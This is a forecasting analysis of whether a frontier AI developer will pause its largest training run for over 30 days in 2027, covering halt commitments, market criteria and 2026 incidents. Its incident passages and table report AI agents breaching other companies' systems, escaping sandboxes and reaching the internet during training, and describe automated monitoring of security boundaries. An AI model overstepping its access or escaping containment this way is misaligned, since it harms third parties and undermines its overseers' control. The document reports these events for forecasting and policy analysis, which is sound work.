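# Estimating the Probability That a Frontier AI Developer Pauses Training for More Than a Month

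## What a halt commitment is and what counts as a month-long pause

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. Several frontier developers have made halt commitments, which are public statements that they will stop or delay training if a stated condition holds. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their training on safety grounds, for periods from 11 days to at least six weeks. Forecasters and traders now estimate the probability of further halts, but these estimates mean little unless the people using them agree on what counts as a pause.

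Halt commitments are part of a wider practice of self-regulation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares companies' protocols for severe risks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and dates the first published ones to September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write such a protocol around the time of the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Twelve had published theirs when METR counted.

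### Where in training a halt can fall

Developers build a model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said this stage alone can take months and occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL) training, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it based on its scores. Both during and after training, the developer runs evaluations, which test the model's abilities and check for dangerous behaviour. The company's staff then use the model internally, often for research, before the company releases it to customers.

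These stages overlap. A company may run RL training on one model while it pretrains the successor, so a stop in one place can leave the other untouched. A security failure is also more likely to interrupt RL training than pretraining. A model in RL training often writes and runs code, and it needs a protected environment to do so, whereas pretraining works through stored data. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down the container service on which training relied, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports. (A container is a sealed-off space in which a program runs.)

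The trigger of a halt commitment is the event or finding that is supposed to set off the halt. It is often a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stricter safeguards or a stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, extends this idea to a whole industry. Under its proposal, when one developer discovers dangerous capabilities in a model, the others learn of it and pause related research too. The developers then analyse the capabilities, put precautions in place, and resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, ranging from a purely voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty to test and stop. Current halt commitments resemble the voluntary version, except that each company generally acts alone.

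A developer can keep a halt commitment without ever pausing training for a month, because it may never declare the condition met. OpenAI has committed to respond, "including by slowing or stopping", whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether that is the case. A halt may also cover less than readers of the commitment expected. OpenAI cited its halt of RL training in the summer of 2026 as an example of the commitment in action, but added that this "did not halt all research". A halt may also be brief. OpenAI's next one lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

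### Partial pause, delay of the largest run, full pause

In a partial pause, a developer stops some training for safety reasons but continues other training of advanced models. OpenAI's two-week stop of RL training on models meant for release was a partial pause.

A delay of the largest run is narrower and usually more serious. The developer stops its largest planned training run, or starts it late, for safety reasons, while smaller training continues. OpenAI's public explanation described its two-week pause and the hold on its largest planned RL run in separate sentences. The distinction matters to a forecaster because the largest run would normally produce the next advance in capability, and a company can halt dozens of small experiments without delaying that advance.

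A full pause stops all training runs above a stated size, measured in total computation. Forecasters already have a way to settle disputes about size. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 computational operations, and it relies on developers' statements or on estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. How much a full pause stops depends on where the developer sets the threshold. If only one of its runs is above the threshold, a full pause is the same as a delay of its largest run.

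In a release hold, unlike a training pause, the developer withholds a finished model from customers. It can continue training other models at full speed. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the halt alongside the year's security incidents. Company statements don't always distinguish release holds from training pauses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, refers to delays in "parts of Astra's development and release". Some forecasting questions deliberately count both. Manifold's play-money market *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* can resolve Yes on a delayed product release alone, so its price does not measure the chance that training stops.

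### Counting more than 30 days

Any threshold is a convention, but there is a case for setting it at a month. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A month is a good part of such a lead. OpenAI's two stops in RL training, of 11 and 14 days, are closer in length to an emergency repair.

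From here on, a pause counts as month-long if it lasts more than 30 consecutive days, meaning that the restart date is at least 31 days after the stop date. Counting the same way gives OpenAI's own figure of 11 days for the pause that ended on 1 October.

A run that starts late has no stop date, so the count begins on the planned start date and ends when training begins. If the developer gives only months, the cautious choice is the shortest interval that fits them. Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least 32 days (30 November to 1 January), which is more than a month. The company's own figure was at least six weeks. A move from November to December could be a delay of only one day. Only elapsed days count, because a developer that announces a six-week pause may end it early.

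Rolling stops, in which work resumes in stages, are harder to count. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped a whole class of work that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads individually and let some resume while others waited. On 1 September, six weeks after the shutdown, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. If a forecaster counted until the last experiment was running again, almost any thorough security overhaul would qualify as a month-long pause. The count therefore follows one identified large run. The hold lasts until that run restarts, even if the developer does small-scale training in the meantime to test its safeguards. If the run stops again later, the count starts over from zero.

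Stops for security reasons count if the danger lies in what the model might do or in what a thief might do with a copy of it. Stops caused by hardware faults, bugs, a shortage of chips or disappointing results do not count. Anthropic's Opus 3.5, due in 2024, was delayed with no new date. The Decoder grouped this with the technical delays then common across the industry, and no one gave a safety reason. Many delays will have mixed causes, and these count only if the developer named safety or security as a main one. The developer need not cite a specific incident. Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted Anthropic's 2026 delay, the longest announced that year, so requiring an incident would exclude it.

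A pause that outsiders learn about only after it ends is measured from the date training stopped to the date it restarted, as long as it is disclosed before a fixed cut-off. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. News of its summer pause came out in stages. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by 30 July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that a breach of another company's systems by OpenAI's agents had forced a pause in training, but the company gave the pause's length and scope only on 18 August.

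### How existing questions define a pause

Forecasting questions come with resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer is Yes or No. Three existing questions look alike, but their criteria differ in almost every clause.

Question 21270 on Metaculus, where users forecast without staking money, is the most demanding on scope. *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) covered a pause on "all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* reproduces the criteria, under which the length of the pause "does not matter". In an earlier Metaculus question, 18736, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, users jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether each of the same three labs would pause "because they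 detect dangerous capabilities". The contract terms of *AIPAUSE*, on the real-money exchange Kalshi, have the broadest wording.

| Clause | Metaculus 21270 | Question 18736, by jleibowich and will_aldred | Kalshi contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | The same three, with a separate answer for each | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind |
| What must stop | All training runs above a certain size | Any of their models | Development or training on any model, or any other AI research |
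| Reason | Safety, cited by the developer | Detection of dangerous capabilities | Safety |
| Announcement | Required | Not mentioned in the title | Not required as such |
| Minimum length | None | None in the title | None |
| Deadline | Before 2026 | Before 2025 | A date set by the exchange; before 2027 in the listed market |

Leaving deadlines aside, suppose one of the three labs tests a half-trained model and finds that it can break into well-defended computer systems. The lab stops RL training of that model for 12 days, continues pretraining a larger one, and publishes an account of the episode, which The New York Times covers. Question 18736 and the Kalshi contract would both resolve Yes. Question 21270 would resolve No because the larger run never stopped. By the definitions above, the episode is only a partial pause and far too short to count as month-long.

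Small changes to the story reverse the answers. If the lab had stopped because of a leaky test environment, with no new finding about the model's abilities, 18736 would probably end as No and Kalshi would still pay. If the lab announced a stop of every run above some size and lifted it the same evening, 21270 would end as Yes with hardly any training lost. If it held back only its largest run for 40 days, 21270 could end as Yes if the company described this as a pause of all runs above a very high threshold, but might not if the company said only that its next model would be late. This choice of words matters in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

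The Kalshi contract is also unclear about what evidence counts. Its full terms accept releases from the four companies as well as reporting by The New York Times. The short rule on the market page names only the newspaper; Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* preserves this rule, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* repeats it. A pause that a company described on its blog but the newspaper did not report would meet the full terms and might fail the short rule. A trader quoted on the Longterm Wiki page also found the question "so weird", arguing that companies routinely pause development over safety concerns. The phrase "any other AI research", read literally, would cover one postponed experiment.

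### What an outsider can observe

Developers do not normally publish their training schedules, and outsiders cannot tell which job has stopped by watching a data centre. So the evidence for a pause is mostly the developer's own statement, and press reports often add little to it. For example, Fortune (2026) reported which OpenAI training was on hold and which continued, but attributed this information to OpenAI.

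A stop in the middle of a run leaves traces inside the company, such as logs and idle machines, which an auditor could inspect. A delay against an unpublished schedule is harder to verify, because the planned date may exist only in internal documents that the company is free to revise. The public knows from Amodei that Anthropic's run was due in November. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports supporting details, including more than 100 additional employees moved to safety and security projects and new restricted computing clusters, but these also come from Amodei's essay. A run that was going to be late anyway, because of a lack of chips or working code, would look the same from outside. Nor can one infer that a safety delay is real from the financial cost of claiming one, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news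 may have contributed.

Even an openly acknowledged hold can be hard to measure. OpenAI called its largest RL run "planned" in August and wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run on 28 August, so it is unclear whether training had begun before the hold. OpenAI also did not say when the hold began. The hold lasted 39 days if it began with the shutdown on 20 July, and it exceeded 30 days only if it began by 28 July.

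Outside evaluators could close part of this gap. METR has reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and Amodei writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access. But evaluators with access may still not confirm what a company tells them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. Until pacing can be verified, any question about pauses can cover only disclosed ones, so a developer that stopped for five weeks without saying so would produce a No.

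### The model question

The question below asks about a delay to a developer's largest run. This is a stricter condition than a partial pause, but it doesn't require a company to stop all its large-scale work. The question covers Meta and the four developers in the Kalshi contract. Because developers describe their runs by stage and seldom report total compute, a delay to either the largest pretraining run or the largest RL run counts. The halt must begin in 2027, which excludes Anthropic's current delay even if the company extends it. Otherwise, the forecast would depend largely on one company's decision in January.

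Will at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hold back its largest planned training run for more than 30 consecutive days, for safety reasons, during calendar year 2027? The "largest planned training run" is the pretraining or RL run that the developer identifies as its largest planned run of that kind, or as the run for its next most capable model. If the developer does not identify it, an estimate by Epoch AI decides. A developer "holds back" a run if it stops the run after the start or starts it later than planned. Other training may continue. A full pause that includes the run also counts, but a release hold alone does not. The stop or missed planned start must fall on or after 1 January 2027, and no later than 30 November, so that at least 31 days have passed by 31 December 2027. If the exact dates are unknown, the shortest interval consistent with the evidence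 applies. A restart of the run ends the count, and an extension of a halt that began in 2026 does not count. The developer must give safety or security as a main reason, for example dangerous capabilities, behaviour outside human control, possible theft of the model, or unfinished safeguards. An order from a public authority on such grounds also suffices. No incident need have occurred. Technical faults, shortages, costs and poor results do not count. The evidence must be an on-record statement by the developer or one of its executives, a published finding by a public authority, or a published report by an outside evaluator with access to the developer's internal records. It must appear by 31 March 2028, even if the halt has already ended; otherwise the question resolves as No. If another company takes over a named developer's frontier training, that company takes its place.

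## What developers have promised and how far promises predict action

All five developers in the model question have promised, alone or jointly, to stop developing a model under some condition. For each promise, a forecaster should check what triggers the halt, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, what stops, for how long, and, usually most important, how the company can get out of the promise.

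### Anthropic's pause pledge and its replacement

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. Anthropic later described this commitment as one it had made regardless of what other developers did.

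Anthropic dropped the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and increase transparency and accountability. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the further reason that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

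Anthropic has reduced its halt commitment to an appendix with three scenarios. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so only while it believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

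The industry in late 2026 fits none of these scenarios well. The leading companies are a few months apart and know little about each other's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. Anthropic is probably not much better informed.

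The trigger is also narrow. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable only if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That happens if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the rate of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. The threshold could still matter in 2027. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models' progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to delay anything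 unless its evidence about competitors also fitted one of the scenarios.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic can wait until the day a new version takes effect to publish it. Five versions took effect between February and July 2026, so the version in force when a trigger occurs in 2027 may differ from the one a forecaster has read.

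Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy revisions that version 3.1 made clear the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even when it has no duty to do so. Its 2026 pretraining delay looks like a use of this freedom, since Amodei described the company's recent measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he proposes. That delay was the longest halt announced in 2026, and it came after Anthropic had dropped its strict pledge, which is a reason not to treat the wording of a halt clause as the main predictor of a halt.

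### OpenAI's duty at the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sorts dangerous abilities into levels, of which Critical is the highest. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In the framework's April 2025 edition, OpenAI promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

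OpenAI writes that standard, so it can shorten or avoid the halt by preparing the safeguards before it declares the threshold crossed. Something close to this happened with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level and announced stronger safeguards. Its largest RL run had resumed four days earlier.

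The 2025 edition also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's most precise stopping rule covers much smaller units of work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes monitoring rules under which automated investigators pass likely violations of critical security boundaries to staff. The staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It could cause many pauses in 2027, but most would probably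 last far less than a month.

In August, OpenAI set no deadline for resuming its largest run. It wanted first to assess model behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying workloads would stay stopped for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. Because of that rewrite, a forecast for 2027 shouldn't lean heavily on the framework's 2025 wording.

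### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the weakest wording on pausing. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan. If the available safeguards are not enough, the plan "may" include pausing deployment or further development. Google DeepMind added that its adoption of these protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

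Meta made a blunter commitment in its Frontier AI Framework, also published in February 2025. It said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario if Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned use. Because of the word "uniquely", the commitment does not apply if a competitor's model already gives the same help.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is mostly about systems in use. For example, xAI set a ceiling for deployment on how often a model may lie in a standard test of honesty. It also said it might temporarily shut down a system if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. Neither measure would stop a training run.

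| Policy | Trigger | Who judges | What stops | Until when | Main exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Safeguards not ready for the next capability level | Anthropic | Development and deployment | Safeguards are adequate | Revising the policy |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Highly capable model, plus a clear lead or well-protected rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Development and deployment, as needed | A strong safety argument, or parity with rivals' protections | Losing the lead, or lacking evidence about rivals |
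| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Further development | Safeguards are specified | Specifying them early; weaker safeguards at a rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Alert threshold reached and safeguards insufficient | Internal governance bodies | Possibly deployment or development | Safeguards are adequate | A hold is optional |
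| Meta, February 2025 | Unique ability to enable a catastrophe | Meta | Development of the model | Risk is reduced | Another model offers the same ability |
| xAI, August 2025 | Imminent threat of serious harm | xAI | A system in use | A narrower response is ready | Training is not covered |

None of these policies sets a minimum length for a halt. A developer could comply fully and restart after a week.

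### Joint promises and the promises of autumn 2026

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so the strictness of the commitment depends on each company's policy.

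The same five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These measures do not oblige any company to halt training, though they could make a halt easier to verify.

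Two weeks earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called on the industry to slow down, adding that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In his November essay, he put part of this into practice. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, explains that once Anthropic has trained a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will wait 14 days before they use that model to develop more capable successors. They may use it sooner for work on safety, security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic may lengthen its own. Even a 60- to 90-day wait would not count as a month-long training pause, because the company could keep training the successor with help from older models.

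Amodei also wrote that Anthropic believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This would be a full stop, with no condition about what competitors do, but it depends on the company's leaders changing their minds. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he holds this belief or why he expects to notice if it became false. The statement might matter in a crisis, but it adds very little to the probability of a six-week delay in an ordinary year.

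OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the same day. They wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control. They proposed limits, to be raised over time, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and a requirement that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Tech Trenches points out that the essay contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, and Altman called the limits "a high-level idea". OpenAI did decide to publish its perplexity progress over time. If it later ties a halt to a published figure, outsiders could check whether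 the condition for halting had been met, which they cannot do with any clause in the table.

In *Our principles*, OpenAI had already allowed for a longer stop. It expects periods in which it must work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". It also reserves the right to change its positions as it learns more.

### Whether the law can enforce a halt clause

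Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* on the legal news service Mondaq. The model question starts on the same day.

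Neither law requires developers to halt training. California's law requires a developer to explain in its framework how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the framework need not cover the decision to begin a training run. If a developer includes a commitment to halt in its framework, the state could penalise it for breaking that commitment. A violation would be hard to prove if the company had promised only to delay "as needed", and a $1 million fine would be a minor expense for a company that had just held an $81 billion share offering, as Anthropic did in November.

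Developers can also keep a halt clause out of the document covered by the law. Anthropic writes in the RSP that it addresses requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks, and Zvi criticises the company for writing one document for the law and another "for real". The law can be applied more easily to false statements. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have halted would take a legal risk even if it had never had a duty to halt.

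Stronger powers exist only as proposals. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An incident on that scale would probably make the developer stop anyway.

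### How often AI companies keep voluntary commitments

The most systematic study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues. They built a scoring rubric from the eight commitments that companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards and applied it to the public record of 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that make up a trained model, with an average of 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Because the researchers credited only what companies had disclosed, a company that scored zero may have secured its weights without saying so publicly.

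The Seoul signatories also promised to publish a safety framework, and by METR's count twelve of the twenty (60 per cent) have done so. Writing one takes a small team a few months at most.

Neither figure measures how likely a company is to keep a promise to halt. A model report or a safety framework is easy to produce and brings good publicity, whereas a month's halt could use up much of a company's lead. The low score on weight security, which is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, suggests that companies comply less when a promise is more expensive to keep, although one category is weak evidence. Halt clauses are also rarely triggered, so a company can have a clean record without ever having had to decide whether to halt.

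Companies may also change a promise before it falls due. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, but it dropped that promise in March 2025. Less than two months later it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its newer one defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete found that the detailed warning-sign tests in the original promise were still missing. Researchers who compared the company's conduct only with the policy in force at the time would have missed the change.

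Smaller lapses followed the same pattern. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It disclosed these lapses itself, judged the added risk minimal, and then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

A moderately demanding promise has had mixed results. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and had an agreement with METR by October. But Zvi writes that the developers have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Developers could likewise shorten a promised halt, for instance from six weeks to three.

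### Weighing an announcement by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far an announcement should move a forecast. Suppose that 10 per cent of developers would hold back their largest run for more than 30 days if their trigger occurred, and that 90 per cent of these developers announce a commitment to halt, as do 60 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 developers, 100 would halt, and 90 of them announce a commitment. Of the 900 that would not halt, 540 also announce one. So 90 of the 630 developers that announce a commitment would halt, which raises the forecast from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

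The same calculation is quicker in odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the announcement if the developer would halt, divided by its probability if the developer would not, which is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, which is again about 14 per cent. The announcement adds only four percentage points because many developers that would not halt also make it.

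The table applies this to four kinds of evidence. The Seoul row reflects that all five developers signed. The percentages in the other rows are assumptions, and forecasters should replace them with their own.

| Evidence | Probability if the developer would halt | Probability if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature of the Seoul commitments | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
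| Blog post promising to halt | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Policy with an exit clause | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Securities filing that discloses a delay | 40% | 5% | 8 | 47% |

A policy with an exit clause is almost as easy to publish as a blog post, because a developer that has no intention of halting can adopt a commitment that lapses when a rival catches up. A policy without exits would be much stronger evidence. If 30 per cent of developers that would halt had one, against 5 per cent of the others, the likelihood ratio would be 6, and finding such a policy would raise the probability of a halt from 10 to 40 per cent.

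The securities filing is the strongest evidence of willingness to pause because it reports a decision already taken. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must submit before it sells shares to the American public. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights against theft. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, and Anthropic also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Few companies unwilling to halt would write this. In the table, the probability that a willing company would write it is only 40 per cent, because most willing companies would have had no delay to report.

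This estimate is sensitive to the assumption that 5 per cent of unwilling developers would file such a statement. The share could be higher, because lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in a filing and a company might describe an ordinary scheduling change as a safety delay. At 10 per cent, the ratio falls to 4 and the posterior to 31 per cent. The filing is also weak evidence about developers other than Anthropic.

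Amodei's essay of 30 November described the same delay as the filing, so multiplying the two ratios, 8 and 1.5, which would raise the posterior to 57 per cent, would count one decision twice. A forecaster who has already used the filing should adjust only for what the essay added, mainly the planned restart in January and Amodei's statement that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then.

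## Training pauses that have happened and the rate they imply

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed six safety-related halts in training between July and early December 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed none.

| Halt | Cause | What stopped | What continued | Start | End | Disclosed | Coding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, RL training | Its agents' breach of the AI company Hugging Face | RL training on the latest models meant for release | Some research, under new controls | On or soon after 20 July | Two weeks later | By 30 July; length on 18 August | Partial pause | OpenAI |
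| OpenAI, largest RL run | The breach, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Not published | 28 August | 18 August | Delay of the largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, held workloads | The same | Work awaiting security upgrades | Work that met the new requirements | From 20 July | Some still held on 1 September | 18 August | Partial pause | OpenAI |
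| Anthropic, RL environments | Its models had reached outside systems during tests | Higher-risk RL environments | Other training, apparently | Not published | After several weeks | 31 August | Partial pause | Fortune |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training had reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Not stated | 20 September | 1 October | By 25 September | Partial pause, probably including the largest RL run | The Tribune |
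| Anthropic, next pretraining run | A higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | Planned for November | January at the earliest | 26 October and 30 November | Delay of the largest run | Associated Press |

OpenAI's three summer halts all followed from one shutdown, so counting them separately would overstate how often companies decide to halt. Grouping halts by decision gives four episodes, two at each company.

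### When OpenAI's hold on its largest run began

OpenAI's pause of its largest RL run lasted a month only if it began by 28 July, and neither of the company's posts about it gives a start date.

Most of the evidence favours a July start. OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the breach and held back some larger RL runs "for longer", which suggests that both stops began together. The shutdown OpenAI ordered after the breach covered frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, so a large RL run could hardly have gone ahead in the last ten days of July.

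The evidence that the hold began in August is OpenAI's finding on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, which Forkast reported came before the hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported the slowdown in Astra's development as news that day. A hold that began on 7 August would have lasted 21 days. The run may not have been due until mid-August, in which case the delay was even shorter, whatever the state of the research clusters in July.

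The hold therefore lasted between 15 and 39 days, since "for longer" rules out anything up to two weeks. The probability that it lasted more than 30 days is perhaps two in three, but that estimate is a judgement about wording. The hold would not count under the model question's rule, which takes the shortest interval that fits the evidence. It still deserves some weight in a forecast of how companies behave.

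The paused workloads are easier to date, but they matter less because none of them was the largest run. On 18 August, OpenAI said a "significant number" of workloads were paused until it had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. By 1 September, some had been paused for 43 days.

### The September pause and its two dates

Press reports give different dates for the start of OpenAI's second pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, dates the incident to 2 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes at length from OpenAI's incident report, gives 20 September, as does Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

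The later date, 20 September, is almost certainly right. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in a post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and The Tribune quotes the company as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, also placed the escape on the weekend before 26 September. The 2 September date may be a misprint with a missing zero, but even a pause that began then would have lasted only 29 days.

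The wider pause probably lasted less than the full 11 days. OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and says it "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. It had made that decision by 25 September, so the other runs were paused for 6 to 11 days.

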